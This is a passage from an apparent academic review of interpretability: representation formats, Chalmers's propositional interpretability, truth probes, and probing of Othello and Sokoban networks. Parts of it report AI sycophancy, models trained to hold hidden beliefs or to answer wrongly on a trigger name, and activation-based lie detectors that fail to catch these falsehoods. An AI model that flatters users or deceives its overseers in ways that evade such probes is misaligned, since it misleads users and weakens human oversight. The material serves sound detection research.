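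Mallory distinguishes three ways of representing. A *nominal* representation has no meaningful structure in common with what it represents, as when a tokeniser assigns an arbitrary number to a word. An *analogue* representation belongs to a system whose structure mirrors some structure in the world. It becomes *structural* only if the network also computes with the relations in that structure. Attention can do this because it compares pairs of activations by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Mallory contrasts this with older recurrent networks, which compress earlier input into one activation and have no operation for comparing its parts. His condition fits the example of the three towns, where the positions function as positions only because the network subtracts them.

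Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, argues that transformers support at most a "linear" format. Borrowing from computer science, he calls sets sublinear because they have no order, lists linear because they have one, and trees and graphs supralinear because they have more structure than lists. This sense of "linear" is unrelated to linear probes. He says cognitive science gives good reason to think that human language needs supralinear formats such as trees.

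His argument starts from what stays the same when the input changes. Let *X* be a sequence of tokens, *P* an operation that shuffles them, and *T* a transformer without a mask or any added information about position. Then

*T*(*PX*) = *P* *T*(*X*),

which means that shuffling the input only shuffles the output. Such a model would have to continue "cats eat fish and" and "fish eat cats and" with the same word. Real models avoid this because their designers add a code for its position to each token. Klein concludes that the basic architecture handles its activations like tiles in a bag, with no built-in order.

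Models that generate text usually have a *mask*, which prevents each token from receiving information from later ones. The mask gives the activations an order, as in a list, but it also prevents later words from changing the activations of earlier ones. For example, "fish" is a verb in "To fish, you need a rod" and a noun in "To fish, you are a giant", but its activations are the same in both sentences because the text up to that point is the same. A system that builds a grammatical tree should be able to go back and attach "fish" differently. Klein thinks that a masked transformer cannot do this and that its format is therefore at most a list. He suspects that the format of transformers without a mask is no richer.

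Klein concedes that this is "not an entirely knockdown argument". The activation for a later word could contain the whole corrected tree, leaving the activation for "fish" as it was. He sees no obvious mechanism for this, since every position would need to be able to hold arbitrarily complex structures. His argument shows that the architecture does not supply a tree, but training could still produce one. Attention also depends on what the activations contain, so a trained network could learn to link a verb to its object wherever they appear in the sentence. Only experiments on trained networks can settle whether they use such links consistently enough for the links to count as a tree.

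Klein and Mallory disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Klein describes the structure that the architecture guarantees for the activations as a whole, while Mallory describes the relations that particular operations use. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo allow for coarser and finer divisions between formats, so a network could be list-like overall and still compute with distances between activations. A probe that recovers a sentence's grammatical tree would not refute Klein, because his position, as Sprevak and Fallon summarise it in *Intro to the Symposium*, is that language models can represent complex linguistic and causal structures in formats that are remarkably simple compared with human ones.

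Klein's alternative account of transformers matters for detecting procedures. Drawing on Liu and colleagues (2022), he suggests that transformers calculate the successive states of a step-by-step machine without going through its steps. For example, a machine that switches to state A whenever it reads a 0 and to state B whenever it reads a 1 needs a hundred steps to read a hundred symbols, but a network can replace every 0 with an A and every 1 with a B simultaneously.

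Adding multi-digit numbers allows a partial shortcut of this kind. A column whose two digits total ten or more always carries a 1, and a column whose digits total eight or less never does, regardless of the incoming carry. A column whose digits total nine carries a 1 only if it receives one. A network could therefore work out most carries in parallel. A probe would then find every carry that the school method produces, even though the network had not followed that method.

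### Propositional interpretability

Chalmers divides research on the inner workings of AI systems into *algorithmic interpretability*, the study of the procedures a system carries out, and *representational interpretability*, the study of what its internal states represent. Representational interpretability has two branches. *Conceptual interpretability* identifies concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and *propositional interpretability* identifies attitudes to whole propositions, such as the belief that the bridge is large. Chalmers argues that identifying concepts is not enough, because *kill* and *humans* are active in both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". The attitude also matters, since a system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal.

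Probes are better at identifying propositions than attitudes towards them. Friedman and Duede give the example of belief and *acceptance*, in which an agent treats something as settled for the purpose of acting without necessarily believing it. A lawyer may accept a client's innocence in this sense during a trial. Philosophers distinguish the two by changing the circumstances, because acceptance varies with the practical stakes, while belief should follow the evidence. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to make this distinction, since either state could let a probe predict the labels. They would combine work on a model's internals with tests of its behaviour in many contexts. Applying Ward's criterion also requires testing in several contexts, because a single context cannot show whether a state could reach its outcome in more than one way.

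Goals are also difficult to probe for. Researchers training a probe for a proposition about a board game can look at the board to see whether the proposition is true, but Chalmers says it is not obvious how to extend probing to goals without independent information about what the goals are. For task identity, researchers can use the task they set as the label, but the network may be pursuing a different goal that happens to produce the same outputs.

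Ordinary beliefs and desires may not suit AI systems, so Chalmers proposes *generalized propositional attitudes*. These include map-like and picture-like representations, which can be true or false of the world even though they are not built like sentences. They also include the states of very simple systems. A thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70, whether or not it has a mind. In a footnote, he says one can treat an intention as an attitude to an action rather than to a proposition, though he thinks it may be a stretch to apply his term to such attitudes.

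This broader notion covers some of what a skill involves. The carried 1 would count, because it represents something true or false. Task identity would count if the network has something like an intention to add. But the notion does not cover the transformation rule, as one of Chalmers's examples shows. He imagines a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. These entries leave out how the program reached its judgement, which is where its skill at chess lies. Chalmers suggests that an extended log could also record the mechanisms behind each attitude. He classifies finding the procedure these mechanisms carry out as algorithmic interpretability.

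Treating the rule as a standing intention leads to Ryle's regress. It would also let anything that behaves regularly have such intentions, so the heart, for example, would intend to pump blood.

Another of Chalmers's examples suggests that a method can detect a disposition without finding a representation of it. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues trained *sparse autoencoders* on activations from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce an activation using only a few of its units at a time, and researchers check what each unit responds to. The largest had 34 million units, about a hundred of which were active at once. One unit responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Another was active when the model was being *sycophantic*, or flattering the user.

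Chalmers doubts that the sycophancy unit corresponds to a concept. A person can flatter others without thinking about flattery, or even without having the concept, so the unit may instead track a tendency in the model's behaviour. The model might have the explicit goal of being sycophantic, but the results do not establish this. Similarly, a unit that is active whenever a model translates well might track the use of that skill without representing translation or containing the rules for it.

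### Whether propositions are the right unit

A network could represent propositions even if its processing does not naturally divide into them. Human thought includes mental images and sensations, and restating much of it as propositions ("I am imagining a picnic table") reveals little about how it works. Chalmers replies that propositional attitudes explain why a system acted and capture general patterns that a list of computations would miss. He grants that an algorithmic explanation will often predict behaviour better, and he does not claim that systems must be built from propositions.

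The objection is stronger for skills because Chalmers defines belief so broadly. He says that someone who believes *p* arguably also has the inactive belief "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, which gives each system infinitely many beliefs. This definition ignores how much work it takes to make an inactive belief active. The very small language model that attempted 983 × 43 got all six partial products right. Together they imply the answer, so if the model believed everything its beliefs implied, it believed the right total while writing the wrong one. Even a complete list of propositions would not show which of the conclusions that follow from a system's representations the system can reach.

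The table distinguishes the kinds of state discussed here by what it would take to find each one. For states that represent something, format is a separate question, and the second row shows how a map-like format changes the test.

| Kind | Condition of success | What would count as it in a network | Method that could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive representation | True or false | An activation that varies with whether a statement holds and that later layers use | A truth probe, followed by an intervention |
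| Descriptive representation in a map-like format | Accurate or inaccurate | Activations whose relations match those between places, and operations that use these relations | A probe for positions, then moving one item to see whether all its distances change |
| Directive representation | Carried out or not | An activation that produces one outcome, such as a correct translation, through different outputs | A probe for task identity, then copying the activation into varied inputs |
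| Pushmi-pullyu representation | Both true or false and carried out or not | Possibly a carried digit, if it passes Ward's test | A probe for what it describes, then an intervention on the next step |
| Trigger | None, because it does not represent anything to be done | An activation that always causes the same operation | Interventions across many contexts |
| Disposition, such as sycophancy | None for the disposition itself | A stable tendency that the weights produce | Tests of behaviour, then a search for units active when it shows |
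| Transformation rule | Neither true nor false, though its results can be right or wrong | A mapping in the weights from one intermediate quantity to the next | Analysis of the weights, with interventions on the quantities |

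## Truth probes in language models

Most work on truth probes builds on three methods published in 2022 and 2023. When a truth probe is linear, its weight vector *w* gives a *truth direction*. Moving an activation along that direction raises the probe's score.

### Labelled statements and averages

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on statements labelled true or false. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), the classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, so it could draw more complicated boundaries than a linear probe. Azaria and Mitchell used two 32-layer language models and trained a separate classifier at each of five layers, from the 16th to the last. To check that a classifier had learnt more than the subject matter, they trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth.

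Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that a much simpler method works about as well on larger models. They average the activations for true statements (μ⁺) and for false ones (μ⁻), and take the difference:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

The two-number example from the first section illustrates this, with sums that carry in place of true statements. The average activation is (2, 0.5) for the training sums that carry and (1, 2.5) for those that don't, so the difference is θ = (1, −2). If we subtract the overall average, (1.5, 1.5), from each activation and score the result along θ, the scores classify all four sums correctly. Adding θ to the activation for 2 + 3, (0, 1), gives (1, −1), the activation for 7 + 8.

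The linear probe described in the first section, a logistic regression, can give a different direction from the difference of means. Suppose the activations also vary with sentence length, along a direction that is not at right angles to the one for truth. Logistic regression tilts *w* to cancel the effect of length. This helps it separate true statements from false ones, but *w* no longer points in the direction along which truth varies. The difference of means still points in that direction, provided true and false statements are equally long on average.

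Marks and Tegmark then tested whether a model uses these directions. They gave it a prompt ending "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and patched in activations from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Patching affected the answer when done at three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the point just before the answer. They suspected the activations at the end of the statement represented its truth, so they added or subtracted θ there.

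Two probes, difference of means and logistic regression, each learnt a direction θ from statements about cities, half of them containing "not". They were then tested on statements about Spanish vocabulary, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". Intervening along θ has an effect of 0 if it changes nothing, and 1 if it makes the model call false statements true as confidently as it does real truths. On LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, the effect was 0.85 for difference of means and 0.33 for logistic regression, although both probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Two probes can therefore decode truth with similar accuracy but differ greatly in how much their directions influence the model's output.

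Marks and Tegmark also computed a direction from text that had a likely or unlikely last word, and it had an effect of 0.70. Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements, so part of the effect may come from probability. Classification gives better evidence that the two differ. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. On datasets where truth and probability diverge like this, probes trained on likely text did worse than chance. However, the statements were all uncontroversial, so the experiments cannot separate truth from what people commonly believe.

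### Contrast-consistent search

Both methods need someone to label the statements. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, avoided this by relying on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They took yes-or-no questions and answered each one both ways to make a *contrast pair*. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, trains a linear probe on many such pairs. If the probe gives one member the probability *p*⁺ and the other *p*⁻, the loss for the pair is

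(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is lowest when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is lowest when one of them is 0. Suppose a probe gives "The city of Paris is in France" a probability of 0.8 and "The city of Paris is not in France" a probability of 0.3. The first term is (1 − 0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.3² = 0.09, so the loss is 0.10. Moving the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05 reduces the loss to 0.0025. Without the second term, a probe could assign 0.5 to every statement and have zero loss.

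Swapping the probabilities, so that the negation gets 0.95, also gives a loss of 0.0025. The method therefore finds a direction but doesn't determine which end means "true", so researchers use some labelled examples to identify it.

A more serious problem is that any feature found in exactly one member of each pair can satisfy both terms. The word "Yes" is such a feature, so the method first removes the average difference between "Yes" and "No" texts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge either. For example, if every question mentioned what some character believed, the probe might pick out the answers that character would accept.

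In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) explain how language models could develop a truth direction that nobody designed. They trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later it developed a direction separating true from false, which helped it predict what came next. On this account, a truth direction can arise because the reliability of a text so far indicates how it will continue.

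### Where truth probes fail

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann (2023) found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on statements containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) note in *Truth is Universal* that the training statements were all affirmative. A probe trained only on such statements could classify "Paris is in France" correctly by detecting the association between Paris and France. It would then also label "Paris is not in France" true, because the same association is present.

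In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured how this failure depends on the layer. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. In a 32-layer Llama model, they trained probes on affirmative statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. Between layers 4 and 10, the AUROC was close to 0, meaning the probes almost always scored false statements higher than true ones. In the middle layers, the probes handled negation well.

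Bürger and colleagues concluded that truth occupies two directions, one that works for all statements and another that reverses when a statement is negated. Poulis and colleagues found that the two are balanced only around the layer that Bürger and colleagues examined. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 9%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for the larger share.

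Probes also respond to sentences that should make no difference. A premise about winter in New York should affect the credibility of a statement about when the city has its shortest days, but random letters should not. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) compared the two effects in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, using school science questions. On their scale, 1 means that an irrelevant premise moved the probe as much as a relevant one. A logistic regression probe trained without premises judged answers with 93% accuracy when a relevant premise came first, but it scored 1.04 for scrambled premises and 0.90 for unrelated ones. Training with premises roughly halved these errors. Schouten and colleagues concluded that current truth probes do not justify attributing beliefs to language models.

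Their intervention gave a more positive result. When they moved a premise's activation towards "false", the probe's probability for a conclusion that followed from the premise fell by up to about ten percentage points. The truth direction therefore plays some part in how the model draws a conclusion from what it has just read.

Models have no basis for classifying some statements as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, made up names to produce such statements, like "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and tested 16 models on these alongside ordinary statements. Two-way (true/false) probes frequently classified the invented statements as true or false with high confidence, even when they were allowed to abstain at low confidence. They got better results by training separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither". The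 directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so a low score for truth does not necessarily mean that the model represents the statement as false. A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because either the model has no information or the probe cannot read it.

Changing the prompt can also make a probe fail. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on bare statements and tested them on the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" Performance fell sharply at many layers, and the directions learnt with and without the question were very different, though different wordings of the question gave similar directions.

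Researchers still use these methods. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, adapts Azaria and Mitchell's classifier to multiple-choice questions by scoring each possible answer. But probes are still not dependable lie detectors. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which could be confirmed from the models' written reasoning. Every activation-based detector did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes on models playing characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed to flag the resulting falsehoods.

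### From facts to sums

A sum is either true or false, but checking it usually takes some computation. If models had one general truth direction, a probe trained on facts about cities should also classify 37 + 15 = 52 as true. Marks and Tegmark found early evidence for such a direction. In the two larger models they studied, probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy. However, comparing two numbers takes little computation.

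Poulis and colleagues tested the idea on harder material, including arithmetic statements with one to three operations, up to (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13. When the model simply read the statements, probes trained on simple facts transferred to negated facts and to pairs of facts joined by "and", but largely failed elsewhere. Part of the reason is that probes could read the truth of simple facts almost perfectly from early or middle layers, whereas the correctness of sums became readable only in much later layers. A researcher who chose a layer because it worked for facts could easily fail to detect the correctness of sums.

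With the question "Is the following correct?" added to the prompt, probes trained on sums now classified simple facts almost perfectly. This doesn't establish that a probe trained on facts would recognise correct sums. The question may also have changed what the probes detected, because the signal for sums now peaked only in the final layers, where a model prepares its answer. The probes could have been detecting an upcoming "yes" or "no", which would look the same whether the statement was about a city or a sum.

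The probes did poorly on longer calculations with either prompt. One trained on two-operation sums had an AUROC of only about 0.65 on three-operation sums. The probes also did poorly on statements that required counting across more than two cities, even though these used the same facts about cities. They did well on two-city statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", perhaps because the model could check the two cities separately. With five cities in the list, a probe trained and tested on such statements had an AUROC of only about 0.75, and most of the drop came when the list grew from two cities to three.

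Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly where a model can retrieve the answer. But their results could mean either that the model worked out the harder answers and represented their correctness in a way that a linear probe missed, or that it never worked them out. They leave a comparison with the model's own performance to future work.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

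Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) separated what a model represents internally from what it outputs in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. In the addition task, the models read a completed sum and replied "True" or "False". With Bob in the prompt, they were trained to reply "True" when the first digit of the answer was one too high. For 27 + 15 = 42, the trained response was therefore "True" with Alice and "False" with Bob, and for 27 + 15 = 52 it was the reverse.

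Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy problems and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They scored each probe by where its performance fell between that of a probe fitted to Bob's mistaken labels (0) and that of one fitted to the correct labels for Alice (1). A difference-of-means probe scored 0.87 on addition, 0.74 on multiplication and 0.68 on subtraction. So in middle layers, the probes usually matched the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one. In later layers, they sometimes matched the model's output instead.

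These shares can make weak results look strong. For subtraction, the gap ran from an AUROC of 0.37 to 0.90, so the probe that recovered 0.68 of it had an AUROC of about 0.73. For modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 113, the gap ran from 0.48 to 0.60. The probe recovered 0.66 of that gap, but its AUROC was only about 0.56, little better than guessing.

Arithmetic may be an easy case, because working out Bob's answer seems to require the correct sum first, which could explain why the model retains that sum even when its output is wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of probe recovered 0.78 of the gap on a task where Bob's mistake doesn't require the correct answer. In that task, the models had to judge whether a city was in the northern hemisphere, and Bob's answers depended on whether it lay east or west.

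These experiments show that a model's activations can retain information about whether an answer is right, even after the model is trained to give a different one. Each probe was trained and tested on the same kind of problem, so the experiments did not test whether a probe trained on facts also works on sums.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

In both sets of experiments, the model read a sum with the answer already filled in. Recognising that 37 + 15 = 52 is right can take much less skill than completing "37 + 15 =". Poulis and colleagues made their false sums by raising or lowering the correct answer by 1 to 10. Of those 20 possible changes, 18 alter the last digit. If all 20 were equally common, a model that could work out only the last digit of the answer would reject 90% of the false sums and accept all the true ones. A truth probe could therefore do very well on a model that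 cannot carry digits when adding.

Bob's mistakes rule out that shortcut, because 42 and 52 end in the same digit. But a rough estimate of the answer would often be enough to choose between them, so success on completed sums is evidence that the model can *check* answers, perhaps by a method that could not produce one.

Conversely, a model might complete "37 + 15 =" correctly without representing, at the layer a researcher probes, that the finished sum is true. The task requires the model to produce the digits but not to check whether they are correct.

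Some researchers instead train probes to predict whether the model's own answer is correct. Iván Vicente Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues (2025) do this from the question alone, before the model answers. This label is closer to ability because it depends on the model's performance, but the probe could still succeed by recognising which questions are hard. For instance, a model is more likely to get sums with many digits wrong, so a probe could learn to detect the length of the numbers without finding anything about how the model adds.

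Researchers could separate recognition from production by giving a model the same addition problems in two forms, as sums to complete and as finished sums with correct or false totals, and comparing the results problem by problem. If the model often completed a sum wrongly while the probe still distinguished the correct total from the false one, the probe would be tracking something the model can recognise but cannot yet produce. Interventions could then test whether the model uses that information when it calculates. Even a model that passed both tests might add in any of several ways, since different procedures can give the same totals.

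### What a score on a command could mean

"Write 3 and carry 1" is a command, so it has no truth value. A truth probe will still give it a score, because the probe's formula turns any activation into a number. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that truth probes gave confident labels even to words such as "the" and "city" partway through a sentence, before the words formed a complete statement. A high score on a command is therefore no reason to think that the model represents the command as true.

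The probe's score might still depend on a related fact, such as whether the command is the right step. "Write 3 and carry 1" is right for a column that adds up to 13 but wrong for one that adds up to 31. Researchers could put the command after each total and see whether the score changed. If it did, the probe might be detecting the proposition that this is the right step. That proposition describes the command, and the network might represent it without being any more likely to carry the command out. The score could also change because of how often such words occur together, so researchers would have to rule this out by testing commands that are common but wrong.

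Adding a probe for "neither true nor false" would not settle the question. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained theirs on statements about invented places, medicines and words. A command made of familiar words is very different from these statements, so there is little reason to expect that probe to recognise it.

Commands also raise the question of *compliance*, or whether a response follows the instruction. Marks and Tegmark exclude this from their definition of truth. They give the example "Answer this question incorrectly: what country is Paris in? Paris is in Egypt". The answer is false but follows the instruction. A truth probe should therefore score it lower than "Paris is in France", and a compliance probe should score it higher. When a request asks for a correct answer, the true response is also the compliant one, so a probe trained only on such requests could be detecting either truth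 or compliance.

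## Networks that play games and control robots

Games have exact rules, so researchers can check every probe label and list what a player must work out before moving. Researchers have studied two networks especially closely, one that predicts moves in Othello and one that solves the puzzle Sokoban. In both, they decoded quantities the network computes before producing a move, changed them, and checked whether the moves changed accordingly.

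### The board inside an Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, such as E3, with no information about the board, colours or rules, and learnt to predict the next square. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. They also trained a version without any of the games that start with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This version still made illegal predictions only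 0.02% of the time, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Linear probes mislabelled at least 20% of squares at every layer, only a little better than the 27% to 29% they mislabelled on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer mislabelled just 1.7% at the seventh layer. Such a probe might have computed the board state itself, but it still mislabelled about 26% on the untrained network, so the trained network must have done much of the computation. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

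Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe works if the labels change. Their linear probes never got more than 75% of squares right when discs were labelled "black" and "white", but reached 99.6% when discs of the current player's colour were labelled "mine" and the opponent's "yours".

A little algebra explains the difference. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc is black when *m* and *t* are equal and white when they differ. A linear probe that reads both numbers gives the score

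*w*₁*m* + *w*₂*t* + *b*.

The scores for the two cases where the disc is black, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2*b*, as do the scores for the two where it is white, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A successful probe would need both black scores to be positive and both white scores to be negative, which is impossible if the sums are equal. A probe with a hidden layer can compute whether *m* and *t* match, which is how it could recover the colours.

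The activations therefore contained the information, but whether a linear probe could find it depended on the choice of label. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Othello's rules treat both players alike, so a network that works with "mine" and "yours" can use the same conditions on every turn. If it worked with colours, the label that seems natural to a person looking at the board, it would need a separate set of conditions for each player.

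### Editing the board

Suppose the first square of a row in Othello is empty, the next two hold the opponent's discs, the fourth holds the current player's disc, and the fifth is empty. The current player can legally move on the first square. If the disc on the fourth square were the opponent's, the row would no longer make that move legal. A network that uses its representation of the board to predict legal moves should stop predicting the move when researchers edit its activations to represent that disc as the opponent's.

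Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits of this kind. Starting at a middle layer, they adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe's output matched the new board, then did the same at each later layer. They took as many of the network's most probable moves as there were legal moves on the new board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Judged against the new board, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case with the edit and 2.68 without it.

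In a repeat of the test on boards that no legal game could reach, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have learnt the legal moves for these boards from examples of them in training, so the process that turns its representation of the board into moves also works on boards that were not in its training data.

Linear directions made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to the activations to change a disc's owner and the "empty" direction to remove a disc. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors after changing an owner and 0.02 after removing a disc, compared with about 2.7 without an edit. They also trained a probe to detect which discs the latest move had flipped. Subtracting the probe's direction made the network predict moves roughly as if a disc had not been flipped, with 0.49 errors instead of 1.69.

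These results show that the network uses the state of each square as an intermediate quantity in its computation. These quantities are truth-valued, since a square either does or doesn't hold one of the current player's discs.

### From the board to legal moves

None of these probes had a label for the rule that makes a move legal, and the edits only provide more examples of its effects.

A person would check each empty square by looking along a line of opposing discs until reaching one of their own. A network could instead separately store all 960 patterns that make a move legal, one for each combination of an empty square, a direction and a number of trapped discs. Either method would be right on every board. A network could also use *heuristics*, rules of thumb that usually give the right answer but can fail on unusual boards.

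Nanda and colleagues found signs that the network has more than one method. If it always computed the board before the moves, the correct board should become readable at an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes readable first, and this became more common as the board filled up. The pattern remained when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that made the legal moves possible. They suggest that simpler shortcuts may be enough late in the game, when most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. The network still used its internal board at that stage, since editing it changed the predictions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit.

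The online report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* examined the earlier step, in which the network works out the board from the list of moves. It found evidence of many independent decision rules, each covering a small part of the board. It suggests that the network probably has nothing more unified than these rules, although it could not rule out a single compact algorithm working alongside them. One commenter replied that such a collection may be close to the best this architecture allows. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many times it can repeat a step. According to Nanda and colleagues, updating the board one move at a time would take 60 layers, one for each move in the longest game, and this network has eight.

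*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the research so far as supporting a two-step procedure, in which the network updates its internal representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Either step could involve heuristics. The procedure is harder to reconcile with the late-game results, unless the network also uses shortcuts alongside the two steps.

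Nanda and colleagues read one small part of the procedure directly from the weights. Once someone has played on a square, it can never be empty again, so the network can find the empty squares by tracking which ones have appeared in the list of moves. The researchers took the vector for each square's token and applied the weights that the first layer's attention step uses to pass information along. They then compared the result with the probe's "empty" direction for that square, using a measure that is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The average was −0.86, so the attention step writes something close to "not empty". A probe for emptiness was 77% accurate before this step and 99% accurate after it.

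Researchers have found intermediate quantities in the Othello network and confirmed that the network uses them, but they have found only fragments of the transformation rule. Task identity is barely relevant because the network has only one task.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player moves around a small maze and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained on this game plans ahead. They trained it by reward alone, without giving it a model to predict how a move would change the board.

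The network is recurrent, meaning it carries activations over from one move to the next. It runs through its three layers three times before each move. Each layer's activations are arranged in 32 grids called *channels*, and each number in a channel corresponds to one square of the board.

Bush and colleagues probed each square for the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each label was up, down, left, right or never. These labels depend on what the network goes on to do, so they are not visible on the board as the owner of an Othello disc is. The researchers therefore ran every level to its end and then labelled the earlier positions.

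A linear probe that read only the 32 numbers for one square predicted both labels far better than a probe that read the board itself. Adding the numbers for the neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network seems to store each part of its plan at the square it concerns. When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though one was sometimes missing.

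The routes formed over several passes through the network, growing forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In some levels, the network first formed a short route, then replaced it with a longer one because the short one was blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the player wait for five moves before acting, the decoded plan predicted the player's later behaviour better with each extra pass. They also probed the network at many points in its training and found that time to wait began to help it solve more levels at about the stage when probes could decode its plans well.

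All these results could come from a part of the network that predicts the player's actions accurately but does not control them. To test whether it does control them, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a direction vector that pointed the player or the box towards the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

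| Edit | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Random vectors, third layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player takes the long way | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box takes the long route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plan therefore influences what the network does. The weaker results for boxes may be partly due to the direction the probe found, since later work found a more effective way to change the same plans.

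### How the plan grows

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studied another network with the same architecture. The researchers found that single channels already stood for directions, so they could read the plan without a probe. In a channel for "right", a high number at a square means that the network will push a box right from that square. They classified 59 of the 96 channels as carrying the plan. Resetting the stored values in those channels at each step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Resetting the other 37 cut it by 10.5%, while resetting 37 randomly chosen plan channels cut it by 41.3%.

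Taufeeque and colleagues also measured how often changing the network's plan made it take a different move that they had chosen. Changing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for directions from a probe. For the player's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlated with the plan, which helped predict moves but did not help control them.

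Once they had identified what the channels stood for, they could interpret the weights that connect them. These weights form *kernels*, small grids that the network applies in the same way at every square, combining the numbers there with those of its neighbours. In a simplified example, six squares form a corridor with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6. The finished plan has high numbers in the "right" channel on squares 1 to 5, and it develops as follows:

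1. Weights that respond to the picture of the board activate the channel on square 1, where the box is, and on square 5, next to the target.
2. One kernel copies activity one square to the right, and another copies it one square to the left. Squares 2 and 4 become active.
3. The same kernels act again and activate square 3, which joins the two ends.

Other kernels copy activity between channels, for example from "right" to "down", so that a route can turn a corner. These kernels are weaker, so routes tend to go straight where they can. At walls and targets, other weights add negative numbers that stop the route from spreading. If a route runs into an obstacle, the copying kernels carry the negative number back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can form.

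When a box has two possible routes, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this on a level with two equally good routes, right then down or down then right. Normally one channel soon became inactive, but both stayed active when the researchers set the weights between them to zero.

The kernels are a transformation rule in the sense used here, because they turn one partial plan into the next. They also reflect the fact that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. A truth probe could test the activations for a statement of that fact, but the network doesn't need such a statement to apply the rule, because its weights copy activity to the square where the box would end up.

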